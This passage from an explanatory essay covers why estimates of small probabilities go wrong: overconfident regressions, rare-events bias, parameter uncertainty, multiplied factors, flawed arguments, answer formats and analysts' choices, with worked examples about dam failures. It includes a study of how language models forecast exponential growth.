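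The direction of the error also depends on the curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability. The logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens as it rises towards 100%. Bai and colleagues prove that any smooth, symmetric curve that keeps flattening from 50% up produces overconfidence at every level. They also constructed a curve that steepens just above 50% before flattening, which produced underconfidence, but only for predictions between about 50% and 51%. No curve can produce underconfidence at every level, because a curve that ends at 100% has to flatten somewhere.

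The theory assumes inputs that follow a bell curve. To check it on real data, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs in five categories, with 3,072 numbers describing each photograph. The regression's predictions were also overconfident.

### When the event is rare

King and Zeng studied events such as wars, which are dozens to thousands of times rarer than non-events in the data. One of their data sets had 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a given year, and only 1,042 of these pairs were at war. They found that logistic regression underestimates the probabilities of such events, and that the error can matter even with thousands of observations. Treating the estimated coefficients as exact when computing a probability adds another error in the same direction.

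Such data contain less information than the number of observations suggests. King and Zeng show that a researcher could keep all the wars, drop nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairs and, with suitable corrections, reach almost the same conclusions. If Lund has records of 10,000 dams but only forty failures, she has two failures for each of her twenty coefficients.

A simpler case helps show what "too small" means. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a thousand, and a forecaster with no inputs estimates that probability from the event's frequency in twenty cases. There is a 98% chance that the event never happens, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 5%, which is fifty times the true probability. The estimates average one in a thousand over many samples, so they are unbiased in percentage points, although nearly all of them are too low.

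A standard remedy for biased coefficients is Firth's correction, which adds a penalty to the likelihood. For a model without inputs, it amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to the data. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, warn that although the correction reduces the bias in the coefficients, it pushes the predicted probabilities towards one half, especially when events are rare. With 30 failures among 100 dams, the estimate rises from 30% to 30.2%, while with one failure it rises from 1% to 1.5%. Puhr and colleagues remove this new bias by adjusting the intercept after fitting.

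### An estimate that fell as the model grew

In late 2020, researchers tested 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne for COVID-19 antibodies, and 77 tested positive. Statisticians adjusted for differences between the donors and the city's population, and their estimate of the share of people with antibodies fell as they included more characteristics. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *When Bayes goes bad*.

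The estimates did not fall in a model that treated the test results as correct, which suggests that rare-events bias was not the cause, even though the event was rare and the model was growing. In simulations of such models, adding characteristics lowered the intercept, but the other coefficients rose enough to offset this, and the estimated prevalence stayed about right.

The trend appeared only when the model also estimated the test's specificity, the share of people without antibodies who correctly test negative. A small change in this parameter can substantially change the estimated prevalence. In an earlier check, 797 of 800 blood samples from before the pandemic had tested negative, which suggests a specificity of 99.6%. At that rate, about 19 of the 77 positive results would be false. If the specificity were 99.4%, about 28 would be false, and the estimated prevalence would drop from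 1.2% to 1.0%, ignoring infections the test missed.

The model was Bayesian, so it started from a prior, a range of plausible values, for each coefficient. Each prior was weak by itself, but together they implied a prior on the city's overall prevalence, which grew stronger with every characteristic added. With no characteristics, all prevalences from 0 to 100% were roughly equally likely in advance, but with five, values in the middle were more likely. Very few tests were positive, which conflicted with this prior. As the model grew, it reconciled the two by lowering its estimate of the specificity, although the data about specificity had not changed, and so attributed more of the positive tests to error.

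A prior that favours middling values would normally pull a low estimate up, but here it pushed the estimate down. Simulations with a known true prevalence confirmed that the bias was downward. The effect largely disappeared when the simulations estimated specificity from 8,000 samples instead of 800, and there was no such trend when the specificity was known. Kuh and colleagues don't name a single cause, but describe a feedback between the parts of the model. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the bias from the number of coefficients, and it was hard to predict even for people who knew how the model worked.

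### Penalising large coefficients

Regularisation is a general way to limit what extra coefficients can do. In its commonest form, the forecaster minimises

(misfit to the data) + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) calculates how penalized logistic models perform when the numbers of coefficients and observations are comparable. The penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero and reduces their variance. It also gives finite estimates when the data separate perfectly and maximum likelihood gives none, because doubling the coefficients now increases the penalty.

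Shrinking the coefficients moves the predictions away from 0 and 1, which counteracts the bias that Sur and Candès found. Bai and colleagues note that shrinking generally reduces the calibration error, but the value of λ with the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. A forecaster who shrinks the coefficients too much will have the opposite bias, with every dam's estimate too close to the average.

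A forecaster can also leave the coefficients alone and rescale the predictions afterwards. In Sur and Candès's simulation with five observations per coefficient, multiplying the predicted log-odds by about 0.38 would turn a prediction of 10% into 30% and a prediction of 1% into 15%, close to how often those events happen. Dividing the log-odds by 1.499 would not be enough, because it would undo the average inflation of the coefficients but not the extra spread that their random errors give to the predictions. The forecaster can estimate the right multiplier from cases not used in the fitting. Machine-learning researchers call this temperature scaling.

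Regularisation is one reason the number of parameters is a poor measure of how freely a model can fit. In a linear model, if a penalty shrinks twenty independent coefficients by half, they use about ten effective degrees of freedom. The simple formulas apply much less well to neural networks, which can have more parameters than training examples. When a linear model has more coefficients than observations, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and how well the model predicts new cases depends on which of them the fitting method picks.

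Larger networks can still be more overconfident. Bai and colleagues cite a study by Guo and colleagues in which an image classifier had an average confidence of 87% but was right only 72% of the time. In the same study, making networks deeper or wider made them more overconfident, even when it also made them more accurate.

### Language models and growth that stops

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that language models' forecasts erred in a particular direction, and traced the errors to the kind of series being forecast. They gave the models the first sixty days of simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and asked them to forecast daily cases up to 210 days ahead. Each forecast consisted of five points of a probability distribution, ranging from the value that the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below to the value it had a 90% chance of falling below.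 In every epidemic, cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure slowed transmission.

More capable models made worse forecasts for series that grew exponentially and then stopped growing. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, where +1 would mean that a more capable model always did better. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which raised their 90% values but hardly moved their 10% values. When the growth stopped, their 90% values were far above the actual outcomes. For series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, the correlation was +0.61.

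The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the trend in Brazilian prices even though its output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues chose these three subjects because growth was known to have broken from its earlier trend, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. They also did not test series that kept accelerating, where a high upper value would be an advantage.

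They made no such selection for measles, where they used 1,339 local epidemics in the United States between 1928 and 1962. More capable models did better two weeks ahead and worse sixteen weeks ahead. But an appendix to the paper shows that, sixteen weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th-percentile forecasts, when 90% should have, so these forecasts were usually too low. The more capable models came closer to the correct share by setting them higher. They scored worse because the penalty grew with a forecast's distance from the outcome, and the occasional overshoot could be enormous. When Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts from a strategy game only on whether the outcome would exceed a threshold, the more capable models did better.

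In this study, capability means a model's score on an index of benchmark tests, not its number of parameters. Sur and Candès's calculation doesn't apply, because a language model's parameters are fitted to its training text and not to the sixty numbers it is given. One experiment did vary size directly, using the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Before the additional training that turns such a model into an assistant, the median error on the epidemics at 210 days was about 190 for the smaller model and 680 for the larger. On series that grew in a straight line without a crash, the two were almost equally accurate.

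The additional training, which left the number of parameters unchanged, made a bigger difference than model size. It raised the larger model's median error on the epidemics from 680 to about 23,000. Even without the most extreme tenth of results at each end, the model's average error was about 36 million billion. No simulated population had more than a million people, so errors that large can only be overestimates.

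## Why very small probabilities are a special case

In one forecaster's set of forecasts, the very small estimates can be too low on average even though the estimates for events whose true probability is very small are too high on average. A probability cannot fall below zero, so an estimate of one in ten thousand can be too high by at most 0.01 percentage points but too low by almost 100, which seems to prove the first conclusion. If the true probability is one in ten thousand, nearly all the room for error lies above it, which seems to prove the second.

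### Starting from the truth or from the estimate

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, describe two lines of psychological research that seemed to contradict each other. In studies of how people revise their opinions, researchers grouped events by objective probability and found that people's answers were generally too cautious. In calibration studies, they grouped events by the answer, counted how often people were right, and concluded that people were generally overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgements.

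*Overconfidence over the lifespan* applies similar reasoning to people's estimates of their own performance. When someone has done extremely badly, the result is easier to overestimate than to underestimate, so imperfect estimates of very bad results will mostly be too high.

Estimates of dam failure can err in both directions at once. Suppose the log-odds of failure for dams in a region follow a bell curve centred on −3 (a probability of 4.7%) with a standard deviation of 1. Lund's estimates of these log-odds have random errors that average zero and also have a standard deviation of 1.

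For dams whose true risk is 0.67%, or −5 in log-odds, half of her estimates are too high and half are too low. But her estimates for these dams average about 1.1%, because an upward error in log-odds adds more percentage points than an equal downward error removes.

The town council doesn't know the true risk, only that Lund's report puts it at 0.67%, and it wants to know how dangerous such dams really are. Many more dams in the region have a risk near 5% than near 0.1%, so among the dams that Lund puts at 0.67%, dangerous ones that she underestimated outnumber safe ones that she overestimated. The formula that corrects for the optimizer's curse applies here too. Because the noise varies as much as the true log-odds do, the true log-odds lie on average halfway between the estimate and the centre of the bell curve. For an estimate of 0.67%, that halfway point is −4, so a typical dam with this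 estimate has a true risk of 1.8%. About 2.3% of such dams fail, because a few are much more dangerous than the rest. By the same formula, a typical dam with an estimate of 27% has a true risk of only 12%.

| Standard deviation of the noise, in log-odds | Typical true risk when the estimate is 0.67% | Typical true risk when the estimate is 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 12% |
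| 2 | 3.2% | 7% |

Noisy estimates are too far from the base rate on both sides, much like the predictions of an overconfident logistic regression, and more noise makes this worse. Extra free parameters can add noise. If each of Lund's inputs adds an independent error of the same size, using sixteen times as many inputs multiplies the standard deviation by four, enough to go from the top row of the table to the bottom. The extra noise may be worth accepting if the inputs also provide information about the dam.

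Anyone who reads a forecast starts from the estimate, so the council should move Lund's 0.67% up, which it can do because it knows what dams in the region are like. The same arithmetic lowered the top estimate in titotal's simulation, where nearly all the threats were extremely improbable. A tiny estimate is probably too low if it is below the base rate for such events, but people may disagree by many orders of magnitude about the base rate for an unprecedented event.

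An estimate can be unbiased in percentage points and still mislead a reader. In *Irrational Exuberance*, James, Radchenko and Rava (2019) imagine a cautious investor who buys only bonds with an estimated 0.1% risk of default. In their simulation, all true probabilities between 0 and 100% are equally common, and the rating agency's estimates are right on average for every true probability. Yet 0.4% of the investor's bonds default, four times as many as she expected. This is the optimizer's curse: she picks the lowest estimates, which tend to be too low. The gap widens as the estimates get noisier.

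James and colleagues measure the error in a risk estimate by dividing it by the estimated risk. A patient who hears that an operation has a 25% risk of death when the true risk is 26% would probably make the same decision with the correct figure. A patient who hears 0.01% when the true risk is 1% might decide differently with the correct figure, although both errors are about one percentage point. Their measure is 0.04 for the first patient and 99 for the second.

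Their correction, like the one for the boxes of gold coins, uses the estimates themselves to learn about the true values, so it works only with many estimates of the same kind.

### Building to an estimated risk

Engineers often choose an acceptable probability and then build to match it. In parts of the Netherlands, for example, the chance that water will rise above the coastal defences must be between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000. Great floods are rare, so engineers have to fit a distribution to the available records and extrapolate. If they treat the fitted parameters as exact when they calculate the chance of a flood, the result is called a plug-in estimate.

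*Failure probability under parameter uncertainty* (Gerrard and Tsanakas, 2010) shows that people who rely on plug-in estimates will see more failures than they planned for. Its main example is an insurer that sets aside enough money to leave a 1% chance of running out, according to a model fitted to ten past losses. If the losses follow an exponential distribution, which has one unknown parameter, insurers who do this will run out 2.3% of the time. If the losses follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the figure is 3.2%. It drops to 2.1% if the insurer knows the mean and estimates only the spread.

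Errors in opposite directions don't cancel because of the shape of the curve. If water levels are normally distributed, a barrier that water should exceed 1% of the time stands 2.33 standard deviations above the average level. Water exceeds it 3.4% of the time if an estimation error makes it half a standard deviation too low, and 0.24% of the time if it is too high by the same amount. The two figures average 1.8%, although the barrier has the right height on average.

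Gerrard and Tsanakas show that heavy-tailed distributions need not have a higher failure rate, even though they produce more extreme values. Raising the constant *e* to the power of each loss turns exponential losses into heavy-tailed Pareto losses. This changes the size of every loss but not their order, so a loss that exceeded the reserve before still exceeds it afterwards, and the failure rate stays the same.

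The same argument applies to adding coefficients to a regression. Suppose Ruiz and Lund both have records of 30 floods and predict the peak water level from a weighted sum of inputs. Each builds a barrier 2.33 estimated standard deviations above the predicted level, expecting water to exceed it 1% of the time.

They make two errors that the 2.33 doesn't allow for. The prediction itself is uncertain, so with *p* coefficients, *n* observations and noise of variance σ², the difference between a new flood and its prediction has a variance of σ²(1 + *p*/*n*). This holds for a flood of average leverage, meaning one whose inputs are about as unusual as those in the records. The engineers also have to estimate σ from the same records, and whenever they underestimate it, they build too low. Dividing a normally distributed error by an independent estimate of its standard deviation gives a t-distribution,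 which has fatter tails than the normal. Therefore

chance that water exceeds the barrier = P(*t* > 2.33 / √(1 + *p*/*n*))

where *t* follows a t-distribution with *n* − *p* degrees of freedom. Here the phrase has its other statistical meaning, the amount of information left over for estimating the noise. Ruiz, with two coefficients, has 28 of these degrees of freedom left, and Lund, with twenty, has ten.

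| Coefficients (30 observations) | Barrier built for 1% | Barrier built for 0.1% | Barrier built for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.29% | 0.004% |
| 15 | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

With twenty coefficients, a barrier designed for a 1% risk fails about five times as often as Lund intended, and one designed for a one-in-a-million risk fails about two thousand times as often. These figures assume that she estimates the noise without bias. If she used maximum likelihood, which divides the sum of squared errors by *n* instead of *n* − *p*, the three figures for a 1% barrier would be 1.9%, 10% and 16%.

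The direction of the error reverses again when we start from the true risk. If a barrier is the correct height for a 1% risk, and Lund estimates its risk many times, each time from new records, her estimates will average more than 1%. An auditor who tested her method on barriers of known risk would think it too pessimistic, even though towns that built to her estimates would flood too often.

Gerrard and Tsanakas offer two corrections. The insurer can aim for a smaller risk than it wants. With ten exponentially distributed losses, it would aim for 0.29% to get 1%. It can also use a predictive distribution, which averages over the plausible values of the parameters instead of treating one set as true. With twenty coefficients and 30 floods, the predictive distribution would place Lund's barrier 3.57 estimated standard deviations above the prediction. Both corrections assume that Lund has chosen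 the right family of distributions and that floods will keep following it.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

When there are no records to fit, forecasters often multiply several judgements. Suppose Lund estimates the risk of a disaster by multiplying her best guesses for four independent quantities, and the true value of each is typically within a factor of about three of her guess. If her uncertainty is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, the product is her median estimate, so she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be above or below it.

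The mean is much higher. Variances add for independent factors, so the standard deviation of the product is √4 × 0.5, or one order of magnitude. If the natural logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve with variance *v*, then

mean = median × *e*^(*v*/2)

One order of magnitude is 2.303 on the natural-log scale, so *v* is 5.30 and the mean is about 14 times the median. The mean is higher because a risk ten times the median raises the average far more than a risk one-tenth of the median lowers it.

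| Number of factors | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 14 |
| 6 | 53 |
| 10 | 750 |

These ratios are calculated without capping probabilities at 100%. A cap makes little difference for tiny risks but a large one for ordinary risks. Suppose Lund multiplies four factors and replaces any product above 100% with 100%. If her median is one in a million, her mean is still about 14 in a million. With a median of 1%, her mean is about 8%, and with a median of 10%, it is about 30%.

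Weighing the cost of a disaster against the cost of preventing it requires the mean probability. Suppose Lund is 90% sure that a dam's risk of failure is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in a thousand. Her median is one in a million, but her mean, which is her overall probability that the dam will fail, is about one in ten thousand. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is about $100,000, but calculating it from the median would give $1,000. An insurer that set premiums from the median would go bankrupt if it covered enough such dams.

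The economist Ezra Karger notes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that if one group puts the risk of extinction at 3% and another at 0.3%, their estimates of the expected damage differ tenfold. He says a disagreement between 50% and 60% might matter less when comparing costs and benefits. He adds that percentage points still matter to someone who wants to bring a risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

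The factor of 14 is a correction only if Lund's spread describes where she thinks the truth lies. If it describes how widely her estimates would scatter around a known truth, they would average 14 times too *high*. To tell which way to adjust a particular estimate, she has to consider how common risks of each size are, as well as how noisy her method is. Lund may have already done this when she chose the spread, and if so, she should take the mean.

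### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the forecaster has set up the problem correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a sound-looking report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the condition that the report's argument is sound. Then

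P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure. It puts this probability at one in a billion. Suppose the reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total probability, which is a thousand times the report's figure, and the case where the argument is sound adds almost nothing. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

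Someone could object that an unsound argument might have made the risk look too high as easily as too low. Rearranging the formula shows when that is true:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

Allowing for mistakes raises the estimate if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and lowers it if the catastrophe is less likely. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for arguments in general, the estimate could move either way. They reply that when a report gives an extremely low figure, practically any other figure is higher. Likewise, allowing for mistakes lowers a figure extremely close to 100%.

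The next table keeps both of the reader's one-in-a-thousand assumptions and varies the report's figure.

| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
| One in a million | 2 in a million |
| One in a thousand | One in a thousand |
| 5% | 4.995% |

At 5% the correction is tiny and goes in the opposite direction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this difference in size to answer a worry about heeding AI warnings. The worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block a project by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. The essay replies that this hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim are far from tiny.

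An argument about AI may have much more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, so a 5% estimate could still change considerably. But the formula alone doesn't determine whether the estimate goes up or down. If there is an even chance that the argument behind the 5% is unsound, a reader who would otherwise put the risk at 1% gets a combined estimate of 3%, and one who would otherwise put it at 10% gets 7.5%.

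Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate roughly how often arguments fail. A study of a large biomedical database found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. It also estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors. They caution that error rates may differ between sciences, and may be lower in the hard sciences than in applied ones.

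They also divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may be a poor application of the theory, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

They treat C as independent of the other two, because one can calculate correctly from a bad model.

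Mistakes in calculation are common even where lives depend on the answer. In hospitals, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it, but that their error rate is not many orders of magnitude lower. They suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

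Free parameters add to this danger. If each of Lund's inputs requires one simple calculation with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, two inputs give a 0.2% chance of at least one mistake and twenty give a 2% chance. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the calculation is wrong, the possibility of a mistake adds two in a million to the risk for two inputs and twenty in a million for twenty. A reader of a report that puts the risk at one in a billion should therefore raise that figure more for the calculation with twenty inputs.

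Ord and colleagues applied their method to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have published no probability for a disaster involving black holes there, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. That figure can serve as the overall probability only if the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody is that reliable at physics, so the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be extraordinarily small.

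That second chance, P(X | not A), is the weakest part of the method. It should be the probability the reader would give the catastrophe without the argument. If a reader already put that probability at one in a trillion, the formula would leave the estimate at about one in a billion. Finding a mistake in a proof that a machine is harmless is not by itself evidence that the machine is dangerous. A reader who starts with one in a thousand is therefore relying on a base rate, just as the council did when it corrected Lund's estimates.

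A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the remaining risk, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when every argument is flawed, adding the second argument cuts the risk from flawed arguments from one in a million to one in a billion. Two arguments that rely on the same theory don't give this protection, because they can fail together, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry did.

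### Percentages and odds

People may also give very different answers to the same question about a tiny risk, depending on the answer format. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and generalists with good forecasting records estimated threats to humanity. The organisers also surveyed the public about human extinction. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, a 750,000-fold difference.

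In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suggested that the word "percent" leads people to think of numbers between 1 and 99. Another reader thought that many people vaguely believe extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and will express this with whatever number sounds small in the format they see. Both accounts fit the result. The two versions of the survey also showed people different examples of probabilities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the format.

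Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so the experiment doesn't show whether 5% is too high or 1 in 15 million is too low. But whole percentages do bias answers upward for anyone who thinks the probability is one in ten thousand, because they must write either 0%, which is 0.01 percentage points too low, or 1%, which is 0.99 points too high. Odds allow errors in either direction, and someone who has just read about lightning deaths and lottery wins may pick a probability that is far too small.

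An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and the generalists were used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the effect in the public was six orders of magnitude. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by even a factor of a hundred, a 3% estimate of extinction would become 0.03%. The survey of the public can't settle this, because it didn't test the experts.

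### Records with little of the rare regime

Forecasters with plenty of data can also misjudge rare events if the data come almost entirely from ordinary times. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines why almost nobody predicted the rise in American inflation in 2021, when consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93%. A standard time-series model with the information available in December 2020 forecast about 3.5%. Forecasts made during 2021 by professional forecasters averaged 3.89%, and projections by the Congressional Budget Office averaged 2.65%, although both had already seen part of the year's inflation.

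Machine-learning methods also predicted moderate inflation, so using a more flexible model did not prevent the error. Stevanović attributes the failure mainly to the sample. Most of the data came from nearly four decades of low and stable inflation, and episodes such as the oil shocks of the 1970s had little weight. When he fitted the same simple model only to data from 1973 to 1980, its forecasts followed the actual path much more closely. In another test he kept the original model and added the errors it had made in 1978 and 1979, which gave a forecast of 6.83%.

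He chose the 1970s after inflation had risen, so these results overstate what a forecaster could have achieved at the time. He defends the choice by noting that in December 2020 supply chains were already under unprecedented pressure, commodity prices were rising and monetary policy was loose. He also tried a version that chose its own historical parallels by giving more weight to periods with similar growth in oil prices, which also closed much of the gap. But the study covers only one surge, and a forecaster who fitted a model to the 1970s whenever oil became more expensive would sometimes predict surges that did not happen.

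Household surveys show a similar pattern. In February 2021, people over 60, who had lived through the 1970s, expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, while people under 40 expected 3.0%. By the middle of the year the gap was nearly two percentage points. Before 2020, when inflation was low, the older group already expected about half a point more than the younger one. Part of their success in 2021 may therefore come from usually expecting high inflation, which made them no better at forecasting when inflation was low.

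Lund's records could be unrepresentative in the same way. Suppose that a strong earthquake strikes the region in one year out of fifty, on average, and raises a dam's chance of failing that year from 0.1% to 20%. The long-run risk is about 0.5% a year. Forty years of records have a 45% chance of containing no such earthquake, and any model fitted to those years will estimate the risk at about 0.1%, however many coefficients it has. If the records happen to contain two earthquakes, the estimate will be about 1.1%, which is too high. Averaged over all the records Lund might have had, her errors cancel. But she has only one set, and if she checks it and finds no earthquake, she knows that her estimate is too low.

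## Choices left to the analyst

Lund could reasonably have made the opposite decisions about partial breaches and small dams. If she wants the dam to look safe, each decision lets her lower the estimate without making a mistake a reviewer could point to.

Suppose an analyst makes k choices, each of which raises or lowers the log-odds of the forecast by the same amount, d. If she tosses a coin for each choice, the average total shift is zero and its standard deviation is d√k, because the variances of independent choices add. If she makes every choice in favour of the same answer, the log-odds shift by kd towards that answer.

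For example, an analyst might make six choices, with d = 0.5, in a forecast that would be 5% if the choices had no effect. Deciding each choice by coin toss would typically give a forecast between 1.5% and 15%. Always taking the higher option would give 51%, and always taking the lower one would give 0.26%. No single choice would look suspicious, since taking the higher option on the first would only raise the forecast from 5% to 8%.

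Few people are that consistent. Suppose the analyst takes the option she prefers with probability 0.5 + e. On average, each choice then moves the log-odds her way by d(0.5 + e) − d(0.5 − e), which is 2ed. Over k choices,

average shift = 2ekd

typical scatter ≈ d√k

The shift grows in proportion to the number of choices, k, while the scatter grows only with the square root of k, so the shift is larger once k exceeds about 1/(4e²). If the analyst takes the preferred option 60% of the time, e is 0.1 and the threshold is 25 choices. The table shows this case for an analyst who prefers high answers, with d = 0.2 and the same 5% starting point.

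| Choices | Average shift in log-odds | Typical scatter | Forecast after the average shift | Chance that the forecast ends up too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5.2% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 6.0% | 68% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.5% | 85% |
| 99 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 73% | 98% |

Shah was right that a critic has to assume a bias before predicting the direction of someone's errors. If the bias e is zero, the average shift is zero for any number of choices. But Vaniver had reason to worry about extra free parameters, because with enough of them, a preference too slight to notice can determine the answer.

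### Findings from random numbers

An analyst who sees each option's result before choosing can follow her preference much more closely. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers who try several analyses and report one that finds an effect. The data were random numbers with no real effect, so a test at the usual 5% level should find an effect 5% of the time.

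| What the simulated researcher may do | How often an effect appears |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first twenty show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

Together, the four freedoms produce about as many false findings as eighteen independent tests would. The simulations counted effects in either direction, so they show that searching can make a nonexistent effect look real but not that it favors positive effects. The errors tend to be positive when the researcher wants a positive effect and keeps looking after finding a negative one.

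Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in an experiment with real people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After the researchers adjusted for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference. The data were genuine and the test was standard, but the song could not have caused the difference in age.

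"False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) assumes that most researchers are honest, and attributes their selective choice of analyses to ambiguity combined with the wish for a significant result. In about thirty articles from one psychology journal, it found that researchers who discarded responses for being "too fast" set the cutoff at 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other values. Any of these is defensible, so a researcher who tries them all can sincerely defend whichever one gives the result she hoped for.

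### Many teams with the same data

Simulations show how an analyst could use her freedom. Researchers have also given the same data to many teams at once to find out what analysts actually do.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams chose 21 different combinations of variables to adjust for. Their estimates ran from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect.

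Before the teams received the data, their leaders said how likely they thought the effect was. The correlation between these beliefs and the final estimates was only 0.14. With 29 teams, its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.49, so the study can't rule out a moderate influence. By the time the teams submitted their final reports, the correlation had risen to 0.43, apparently because people had changed their minds to fit their results. A critic who asked about their beliefs only at the end might have wrongly concluded that the beliefs came first.

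In a larger experiment, reported in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams again disagreed widely, in both their numbers and their conclusions. Their expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted what they found. Even after the organisers had coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, more than 95% of the variance in the results remained unexplained.

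Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. They could choose different measures of immigration and study attitudes to jobs, healthcare, pensions, unemployment, redistribution or housing. Immigration might affect support for pensions and housing differently, so two teams could disagree and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation, in which a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. If so, how to interpret a vague hypothesis was one more choice left to the analyst.

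### Ideology and the immigration estimates

Before analysing anything, the researchers in that experiment had also said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used these answers to classify 71 of the teams as pro-immigration (31), anti-immigration (nine) or moderate (the rest). After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams tended to report that immigration increases support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams that it reduces support. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

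Five decisions accounted for about two thirds of the gap. They included whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into one score, whether to measure immigration by the number of residents born abroad or by yearly arrivals, and whether to use every available country. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest estimates on average, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. No single decision mattered much by itself. Two choices can have an effect together that neither has alone, which the model with k separate choices does not account for.

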